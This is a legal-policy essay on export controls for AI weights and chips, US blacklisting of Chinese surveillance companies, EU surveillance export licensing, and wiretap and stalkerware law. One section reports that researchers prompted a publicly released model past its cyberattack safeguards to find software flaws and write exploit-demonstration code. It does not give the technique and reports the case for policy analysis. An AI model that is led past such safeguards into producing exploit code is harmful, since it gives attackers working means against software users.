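The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS gives sensitive items a control number, which determines where they may go without a license. An item without a control number may still need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, as several Chinese camera makers are, or works for military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia.

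The restriction still applies to an item after it is sold. If a company in Texas sells a server full of advanced chips to a dealer in Dubai, the dealer may need an American license to resell it to a laboratory in China, even if no contract mentions one. A transfer can also count as an export without crossing a border. If the Texas company gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer visiting its office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

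A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent, and can bar a company from exporting. It doesn't need to own a copyright, show that the violator accepted any terms, or prove a loss. Tarn would have trouble with these points in its suit against Hallmere. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of about $45 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, whose journal had published the ChatBIT paper. No developer has faced comparable enforcement for publishing a model.

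### Encryption and the freedom to publish

The export rules don't apply to most technology and software that the owner has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit meets this condition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this publication exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information.

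*BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that whether open weights fall outside the controls can depend on their license terms. A ban on surveillance probably makes no difference, because it restricts how people use the weights, not whether they may share them. A developer that approves each recipient and forbids sharing, as Meta tried to do with the first LLaMA, has a weaker claim to have published its weights. Developers that try hardest to control who gets their weights are therefore the most likely to need an export license.

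The exclusion is older than the internet, but in the 1990s the State Department did not apply it to strong encryption software, which it classed as a weapon even when the software was public. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the government did not control the export of books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it.

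Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the following year that source code is speech. After President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, Patel ruled against the new rules as well.

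In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a license to publish it was a prior restraint, a rule that speakers must get official approval first. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge decisions in court.

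The victory never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online after notifying it. The larger panel never ruled. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, though it did not strike down the controls.

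Neither decision covers weights. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code and did not decide how compiled programs should be treated. Weights look more like compiled programs, since people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. But researchers do publish weights so that others can check their results, and some study the numbers directly to learn how models work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. After *Bernstein*, these would presumably include clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. The 2018 act limits court access by exempting most export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

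### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first export control on model weights came on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created a control number, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* quotes the stated aim of having such weights stored outside the United States "only under stringent security conditions". According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule, the control would also have covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad, if the facility that produced them was based on American technology.

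The control applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in fine-tuning. A leading AI chip of the time could do about 10^15 operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at full speed would have taken about two months to reach the threshold.

BIS exempted published weights however much computing power was used to train them. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would have been little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. The government justified the exemption by arguing that the benefits of open weights currently outweighed the risks, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. That justification left room to change the policy later.

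Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The formal withdrawal was slow, and BIS (2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" in guidance dated May 31, 2026, but the control on weights never took effect in practice.

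Enforcing the control would not have affected the camera systems described earlier. Training a face-recognition model on eight of those chips for a week would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/20,000 of the threshold. A control aimed at surveillance would have to be based on what a model does. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for facial-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but it does not appear to have finalized it. The publication exclusion would have exempted downloads of a model like AdaFace in any case.

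### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on computer defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

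The government heard about this, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by turning off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Within hours, it had withdrawn a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

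Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public notice. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in a short list of countries, yet it applied equally to people with no tie to those services or countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

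The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models.

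According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models for testing.

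Commerce's power to do this is doubtful. A user of a hosted model receives answers but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. The government's best counterargument is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program with enough effort, and Harvard Law Review points out that the rules on deemed exports still exclude compiled programs.

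Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best. Controlling only those would not have affected ordinary customers and would mainly have locked out the company's foreign staff. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### The same order against published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights under a permissive license on June 9, people in dozens of countries would have had copies by the evening of June 12. The publication exclusion would also have put the model outside the rules that the letter invoked. Commerce could have tried to remove weights from the exclusion, as the government once did with encryption, but it would have faced an argument like Bernstein's.

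Even a valid order would have achieved little, because the copies abroad would have kept working after Anthropic and Hugging Face removed the files. Anyone who passed on a copy might have been violating American law, but BIS would have had to find that person first. Anthropic also could not have imposed its repair, because a person running the model at home could leave out the new filter.

The government can still restrict help from Americans, who may not knowingly support military intelligence work in China and certain other countries without a license, even if the software involved falls outside the export rules. An American engineer who helped the ChatBIT team adapt Llama could therefore have committed a crime, although the same engineer could legally have posted a general guide to fine-tuning it. This restriction matters only where an operator needs American help, and the ChatBIT team,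 as far as its paper shows, did not.

Foreign developers can also publish their own models. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, as a Lawfare article pointed out. Commerce had put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, which limits what it can buy from Americans but does not stop it from publishing models.

### Chips, rented and sold

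Khawam begins with the June order and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning points that everyone has to pass through and where officials can find someone to hold responsible. No such point exists once weights have been downloaded, so controls on open models have to apply earlier, to the developer before release or to the chips used for training.

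Chips are much easier to control than files. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones, and each chip has to be physically shipped and can't be copied like a file. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers in other countries, because the controls applied to the hardware and not to customers using it over the internet.

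BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule also requires a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

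The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order. BIS attached the license requirement to the chips, which are plainly covered, and made their use by Chinese customers the reason for it, so it did not have to treat remote use as an export. Enforcement still depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. But investigators can start with the data center, which is a large building with an owner, a power bill and an American supplier.

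If it works, the rule could slow the training of the next large Chinese models, including open ones. But surveillance needs far less computing than frontier research. One ordinary graphics card can run Whisper or a person detector, and some cameras can do the detection themselves. An August 2026 Just Security article concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open-weight releases and communities that adapt them. The delay probably matters even less for surveillance, because the models it needs are small and already public.

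### Restricting models before release

The government can still block a model's release before the developer publishes it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless the government could also ban models that fail, including open-weight ones. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that "a US ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", since bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. The article likens this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding.

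The comparison with gun laws helps only with part of the problem. Those laws work partly because guns cost money and have to cross borders, while copying or sending a model costs almost nothing. Peng's objection is therefore strong against a ban on weights that are already public, but much weaker against a ban on release, because people abroad can't download a model that an American developer never publishes, unless someone steals it. A ban on release would work only until a developer in another country released an equally good model, though for the most advanced models that could take months.

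Export licensing is a poor way to impose such a ban. Another Just Security article argues that it would end open access by forcing developers to check every recipient's identity, and that it would do little about misuse inside the United States. Much of the surveillance discussed here is domestic. An American landlord who uses the weights to record tenants, or an American police department that uses them to follow protesters, exports nothing, so export licensing would not stop either.

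Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying more on the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often better placed to deal with misuse. That is reasonable for cyberattacks run through a cloud service, but it doesn't help with a face-recognition model running inside a police station, because no firm provides access to the model.

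The American debate has since moved toward Chinese models. By early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described sanctions as "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to another Lawfare article. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of origin. This approach makes more sense for surveillance than restricting Chinese models, since a face matcher is equally intrusive wherever it was developed, but the tests would have to cover recognition and tracking as well as weapons and hacking.

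An American ban on Chinese models would mostly change which models American companies use. Police in China would keep using DeepSeek, which they can run without American permission.

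## The US trade blacklist and Chinese surveillance companies

American officials have also restricted what companies that build surveillance systems can buy. On October 9, 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), implicates them in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

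Twenty of the 28 organizations added to the blacklist were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional Public Security Bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua are two of the world's largest makers of security cameras. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop face recognition, and iFlytek develops voice recognition. Meiya Pico makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers. The eighth company, Yixin, is less well known. The listing remains the clearest attempt to use export control against surveillance by camera and microphone.

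### What the listing blocked

A committee of officials from several departments can list a company with only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. It adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The 2019 rule took effect the day it was published, though goods already on their way could still be delivered.

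The license requirement covers everything subject to the export rules, including ordinary items that anyone else in China could buy freely. BIS presumes it will refuse a license, except for a few kinds of goods, such as protection against chemical and biological agents, which it considers case by case. As a law firm reminded the security industry on JD Supra at the time, the requirement applies wherever the sale takes place, so American processors, hard drives and proprietary software all needed a license.

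The blacklist generally covered a product made outside the United States only if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, so many Asian chip suppliers could keep selling to the listed companies. In October 2022 BIS extended its controls on foreign-made chips for several of these companies, including Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. Listing a parent company also did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries, and BIS did not add five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang until March 2023.

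### What it left open

The Entity List restricts what a listed company can buy but does not stop it from selling. The 2019 rule did not prevent a shop in Ohio or a city government in Brazil from installing Hikvision cameras.

Because of the publication exclusion, the rule also did not cover published research or open-source software. A Hikvision engineer could still read every paper from the main vision conferences and download a person detector under Apache 2.0. An American company would have needed a license to send Hikvision a private version of the same software. The listed companies also kept publishing their own models. In 2021 Megvii released YOLOX, a YOLO-style detector, under Apache 2.0, and American camera makers are free to use it.

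The listing could therefore make hardware harder to get, but it had little effect on the supply of models. Even for hardware, the camera makers had more substitutes than a company that depends on the most advanced chips.

### Hikvision's sales before and after

Hikvision is the best company to examine because it publishes detailed accounts. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) covers the last full year before the listing, and Hikvision (2026) gives the results for 2025. Figures for the years between come from the company's statements and, for 2024, from SecurityInformed (2025).

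| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on the previous year | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.84 | 18.9% | 11.35 |
| 2019 (listed in October) | 57.66 | 15.7% | 12.41 |
| 2020 | 63.50 | 10.1% | 13.39 |
| 2021 | 81.42 | 28.2% | 16.80 |
| 2024 | 92.50 | 3.5% | 11.98 |
| 2025 | 92.51 | 0.01% | 14.20 |

Hikvision's revenue grew by 60% between 2019 and 2025. Its overseas revenue grew faster, from 16.24 billion yuan to 27.22 billion, according to the company, and rose from 28% to 29% of the total. In the first half of 2020, the first full half-year after the listing, overseas sales grew by 8.6% while sales in China fell by 1.5% (Platonov, 2020, *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020*). The pandemic affected both markets, but an export control that had badly damaged the company's products should have hurt sales everywhere.

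Hikvision's profit is better evidence that the listing had an effect. It grew by only 14% over the same six years, so the company now keeps a smaller share of its revenue as profit. Replacing American parts may have raised its costs. But before the listing, Chen had already reported in the South China Morning Post that Hikvision's profit growth in 2018 was its slowest in more than a decade, with trouble in overseas markets.

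The companies prepared for a loss of supply. Dahua's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) describes backup designs and a wider range of suppliers for key materials. Hikvision says it worked with suppliers to keep production stable and raised its research spending from 9.0% of revenue in 2018 to 10.0% in 2020. That increase was smaller than the one between 2017 and 2018, so it may have continued an existing trend.

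Chip substitution became harder in 2020, when the United States cut off HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the telecom company Huawei, from the foreign factories that made its advanced chips. Many Chinese cameras relied on HiSilicon processors, so camera makers had to replace some of their Chinese chips too. Their continued sales suggest that they found enough alternatives.

### Later bans and the Chinese market

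Several other measures affected the same companies, so a fall in sales after 2019 could be due to any of them. US law has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment since August 2019, two months before the listing, and since August 2020 it has also covered contractors that use the equipment. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models from the two companies for most security uses, which in practice kept those models off the American market. The same month, Britain told its government departments to stop installing Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites. Dahua sold its American subsidiary in 2024.

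These measures apply to customers, so they can reduce sales directly. But they apply only in particular countries, and Hikvision says its recent overseas growth came especially from emerging markets. The listing probably caused little of the loss of sales in the United States.

The Treasury Department bars Americans from owning shares in companies on a separate list, which came to include Hikvision and, from December 2021, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

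The Chinese market accounts for much of the rest. Hikvision's total revenue barely changed in 2025 while its overseas revenue grew, so its business at home must have shrunk. Local governments, which are major buyers of surveillance systems, had less to spend after the pandemic and the collapse of the property market. SenseTime's revenue from city-management systems fell by about half in 2022. American export rules did not bind these customers, and a company's camera sales to the Chinese police can fall because the police have run short of money.

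### Estimates across listed companies

A company's own accounts cannot show how it would have done without the listing. Economists estimate this by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones:

effect = (change at listed companies) − (change at similar unlisted companies)

If a listed company's revenue rises from 100 to 110 while that of its unlisted counterparts rises from 100 to 150, the method attributes a shortfall of 40 to the listing, even though the listed company grew. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

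Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, applied this method to financial data from 2012 to 2024. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. They estimated that listed companies had on average 58% less revenue, 33% fewer employees and 36% fewer assets than they would otherwise have had. The revenue gap was 35% after one year and 82% after five. They found no significant effect on companies' profit or ability to meet their debts, and concluded that listing shrinks companies but usually doesn't force them out of business.

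These figures are a poor guide to the surveillance companies. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list had enough data, and they came from every listed sector. Their average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan, roughly a seventieth of Hikvision's. Revenues varied so little around that average that a company of Hikvision's size can't have been in the sample, unless the researchers capped extreme values. If listing had cut Hikvision's revenue by 58%, its 2025 revenue without the listing would have been about 220 billion yuan. To reach that, it would have had to grow by 25% a year for six years, much faster than it grew before the listing.

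Albertson and colleagues also included only companies with at least three years of data after listing. This leaves out companies that failed quickly, so the finding on solvency is less reassuring than it looks. Listing is also not random, because Washington lists companies it already distrusts, and these may lose foreign customers or face other sanctions around the same time.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared companies blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with companies in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, as measured by citations in later patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. The decline was smaller among the most innovative companies. After blacklisting,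 companies collaborated less with Americans and more with inventors in advanced Asian economies.

This is the best evidence that the listing damaged something other than the supply of parts. When an American engineer stops working with a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory loses access to knowledge that is not in any published paper. The effect is modest, though, and patents are an imperfect measure of what a company can build.

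Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending at blacklisted companies between 2015 and 2022. The companies' assets shrank, which may explain why other studies found research spending rising as a share of assets. Companies for which BIS presumes it will deny export license applications, as it does for most sales to the October 2019 group, received more Chinese government subsidies after they were blacklisted. The subsidies offset some of the loss and may have made companies that the US punished for working with the Chinese state more dependent on it.

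### Investors, customers and reputation

The blacklisting may have worked mainly as a public accusation. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2019) expected little effect on the companies' profits but called it "really bad for their image". Image matters most to a company about to go public, and Megvii, then valued at $4 billion, was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Los Angeles Times' *China's leading AI start-ups hit by U.S. blacklisting* (2019) described that sale as in doubt and billions of dollars of foreign investment as exposed.

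Megvii never completed its Hong Kong listing. It later applied to list in Shanghai but withdrew in 2024, and Yitu dropped its application there in 2021. SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong at the end of 2021, after a short delay when the US Treasury imposed its investment ban during the offering. All three companies were losing money, which alone would give investors reason to hesitate.

Chinese AI start-ups also found American companies worried about working with them, according to The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’*. WorldECR (2019) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime. Albertson and colleagues suggest that a listing may warn customers of risk, which would help explain why the companies' sales fell so much after a restriction on their purchases.

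The damage was uneven and partly temporary. The US restrictions at first cut Megvii's earnings, but its revenue had returned to its earlier level by July 2020, according to Biometric Update, citing the Financial Times. SenseTime had raised $1 billion from private investors that year and was pursuing business in Thailand, Japan and Singapore. Feng and Xue (2020), in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*, concluded that the restrictions had affected supplies less than the companies feared. The companies were more concerned with finding customers outside surveillance, the largest use of AI in China in 2019. Washington would welcome that change, but the companies also had commercial reasons for it.

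One later event is better evidence that reputation matters. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that Hikvision was ending its contracts with local authorities in Xinjiang. The five subsidiaries blacklisted the year before had carried out those contracts. Hikvision had a large foreign business to protect from export controls and purchasing bans. But it withdrew more than five years after it was first blacklisted, and the police presumably kept the cameras.

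No study appears to have measured whether the listing reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. The rule's stated aim was only to keep American items from being used in the abuses. Much of the surveillance network was already in place in 2019, and the police could buy replacements from Chinese companies.

### The 2024 proposal on face recognition

The Entity List names buyers, so it has no effect on the sale of a face-recognition system to a police force that is not on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a rule that would also have controlled the systems themselves, covering those used for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), the proposed rule exempted systems that check one person's identity to unlock a phone, a car or a building.

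Exporters would have needed a license for most countries except NATO allies and a few others, such as Japan and Australia, according to the National Law Review. A separate part of the package would have restricted Americans' support for certain foreign security services, much as existing rules restrict support for foreign military intelligence.

The hard part is deciding what a system is designed for, because a model that matches one face to a passport photograph can also search a crowd if an operator connects it to a camera feed and a database. In *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16498 (89 FR 60998)*, the University of California supported the proposal but asked for a more specific definition of face-recognition systems.

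BIS extended the comment period to October 15, 2024, and appears to have neither finalized the proposal nor formally withdrawn it. The rule would mainly have restricted American exporters. Chinese companies already had their own face-recognition systems and could sell them to the same police forces.

### Europe's licensing of surveillance exports

The European Union relies on licensing individual exports under Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Sales to China had added to the pressure for stricter rules. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had supplied face-recognition equipment to the Shanghai police.

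The regulation requires licenses for items on a control list, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. An exporter also needs a license for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if national authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must inform the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. The regulation can therefore cover new products without an update to the list, and any buyer outside the EU.

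The EU's catch-all control is weak against camera surveillance because it defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed for covert monitoring of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Cameras in a public square are usually visible, and they collect images of the street rather than data from such systems. Under the Commission's guidelines of October 2024, face-recognition software could qualify, for example if it analyzes stored video, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. Ordinary video surveillance of public places falls outside the definition under the same guidelines. The Xinjiang police did not hide most of their cameras, so a European company supplying a similar system could argue that the catch-all did not apply.

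The licensing figures also suggest that face recognition plays a small part. In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications, and 18 for software that breaks into devices. That leaves at most 23 for everything else, including any face recognition.

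Authorities approved 293 exports and refused 13, or about 4% of their decisions. In 2023 they had approved 330 and refused 20, about 6%. Exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal, so a low refusal rate does not prove that the controls are weak. But the published figures do not include abandoned sales or the number of times authorities used the catch-all to stop an export.

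## Wiretap and biometric privacy laws

Bugging a neighbor's kitchen is a crime in the United States, whichever model transcribes the recording and whatever that model's license allows. The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and extended to email and other electronic messages in 1986, forbids both secret interception and the sale of tools made mainly for it. Many states also have recording laws, and Illinois has a law on face and voice data. Prosecutors can enforce most of these laws, and the people recorded can often sue, a right that few model licenses give them.

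### The ban on interception

The main offense in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) is intentionally intercepting a phone call, a spoken conversation or a digital message, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. A spoken conversation counts only if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it, so a quarrel in a crowded bar probably doesn't qualify. It is also a crime to use the contents of a conversation knowing that someone intercepted it illegally. A person who runs Whisper on a recording they know is illegal could therefore break the law even if someone else made the recording.

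Consent is the most important exception. Under federal law one participant's consent is enough, so people may secretly record their own calls unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as blackmail. California and roughly a dozen other states require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. A landlord who hides a microphone in a tenant's living room normally has nobody's consent, and so breaks federal law in any state.

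Victims can sue without proving a loss. Under the U.S. Code's *Recovery of civil damages authorized*, a court may award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger. The fixed sum is $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is more. A tenant whom a landlord recorded for 300 days could receive $30,000, and fifty tenants whose building the landlord bugged for a month could receive $500,000 in total. The court can add lawyers' fees. Tarn, the model developer in the hypothetical lawsuit, would have trouble proving that the same recordings had caused it any loss.

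The two-year limit for suing starts only when the victim has a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation. This helps victims who find a microphone years later, but not those who never find it.

### When the police want to listen

Police officers may record a conversation without a court order if one participant agrees, as when an informant wears a microphone. Otherwise they normally need an order under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*. The judge must find probable cause that the target is involved in one of the serious crimes listed in the law and that the interception will produce evidence of it. Officers must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days, though a judge can extend it, and officers must try not to capture unrelated conversations. The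 judge normally has to notify the people named in the order within 90 days after it ends.

Courts authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, 58% fewer than in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Police surveillance may not have fallen as much, because the report excludes recordings made with one participant's consent, location tracking and cameras. Wiretaps with cost data cost an average of $92,963, including installing the equipment and monitoring the conversations. A speech model could do part of the monitoring for almost nothing. The police would still need a judge's order, and breaching a model license that banned law-enforcement use would probably not make a lawful wiretap illegal.

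### Cameras without sound

The Wiretap Act leaves much video surveillance uncovered. In 1988 federal agents were investigating Ropex, a Los Angeles gold and jewelry business that they suspected of laundering drug money. They asked a judge for permission to hide microphones and silent cameras in its offices. The cameras filmed nine of the defendants receiving, counting and packing cash, but the trial judge excluded the footage because he read the Act as prohibiting silent video.

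The full Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992). The Act covers communications, and a camera that films people counting money does not intercept one. A separate law on foreign intelligence covers both sound and pictures, so Congress had regulated every combination except silent video in domestic investigations. The judges thought this might look lopsided but said they could not rewrite the statute.

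Federal appeals courts have applied the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, to secret filming in private places. Officers need a warrant that meets several of the Wiretap Act's standards, including the 30-day limit. *Video Surveillance*, an archived page of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, lists six appeals courts that take this approach.

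The Fourth Amendment does not bind a shop owner, an employer or a landlord. Many states ban hidden cameras in places such as bedrooms and changing rooms, but a store that silently films its aisles and follows each shopper with a tracking model is generally outside both the Wiretap Act and these state laws. More than thirty years after *Koyomejian*, *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies* (2025) still describes silent video as an area of concern. The 1986 Senate report that the judges quoted does treat tapping into someone else's closed-circuit feed as an interception, so a hacker who watches a store's cameras can break the Act even though the store's own filming does not.

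The Wiretap Act may cover the use of lip-reading models on silent footage. It defines interception as "the aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents with a device, and an operator who runs such a model is trying to acquire spoken words. A prosecutor could argue that this is an interception of an oral communication. The Act also punishes attempts, so frequent mistakes by the model would not be a complete defense. The Ropex footage did not raise the question of lip-reading, and no court appears to have decided it.

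### Tools made for secret listening

Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, it is a crime to make, possess, sell or ship a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is again five years, and the government can seize the devices.

The test concerns a product's design, so it doesn't cover ordinary equipment that somebody misuses. *United States v. Herring* quotes an earlier ruling, *United States v. Schweihs*, which held that Congress chose not to ban products with varied open uses, even if people could also use them secretly. A tape recorder is legal to sell, but selling a working microphone hidden inside a wall socket is much harder to defend.

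The law is stricter about advertising. It prohibits advertising any recording device in a way that promotes secret interception, even if the device has many legitimate uses. A company could therefore sell a baby monitor legally but commit a crime by advertising it as a device to hide in a spouse's car.

Selling the product unassembled doesn't avoid the law either. The Justice Department's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"* extends the term to a set of parts intended for a listening device that a buyer can readily assemble. A kit with a small microphone, a speech model and software that hides both could qualify, although the speech model alone would not.

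The law exempts communications companies doing their normal business, and federal, state and local government agencies and their contractors. Unlike the export rules, it has no general exception for material that is already public. Someone who publishes a free app designed to hide on a phone and record its owner can't defend themselves by saying they gave it away, though they might argue that the First Amendment protects the code.

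### The record against spyware makers

Stalkerware is software that someone secretly installs on another person's phone or computer to monitor them. Hammad Akbar, a Danish citizen, sold a stalkerware app called StealthGenie, which could monitor calls, texts and videos. In 2014 he pleaded guilty in Virginia, in what VOA calls the first criminal conviction over the advertising and sale of a phone spyware app. The judge fined him $500,000 and made him hand over the source code. According to The American Bazaar, he served no prison time beyond the ten days he spent in jail after his arrest, and he told the court that he would not have sold the app if he had known it was illegal. The Justice Department announced that the government had also obtained a court order permanently shutting StealthGenie down.

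The next conviction came more than eleven years later. Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale, a Michigan company whose program recorded video of the victim's screen and let the customer watch it online. He advertised it on YouTube as a way to catch a dishonest spouse. An undercover federal agent posed as a customer and marketing partner, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026 and received a $5,000 fine and supervised release, with no prison time beyond one day already served.

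Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that Fleming's website warned customers not to use the program illegally but also promoted it for spying on partners and employees. The warning did not protect him, because the government could cite the program's design and advertising. A surveillance ban in a hidden recorder's license would presumably not protect its maker either.

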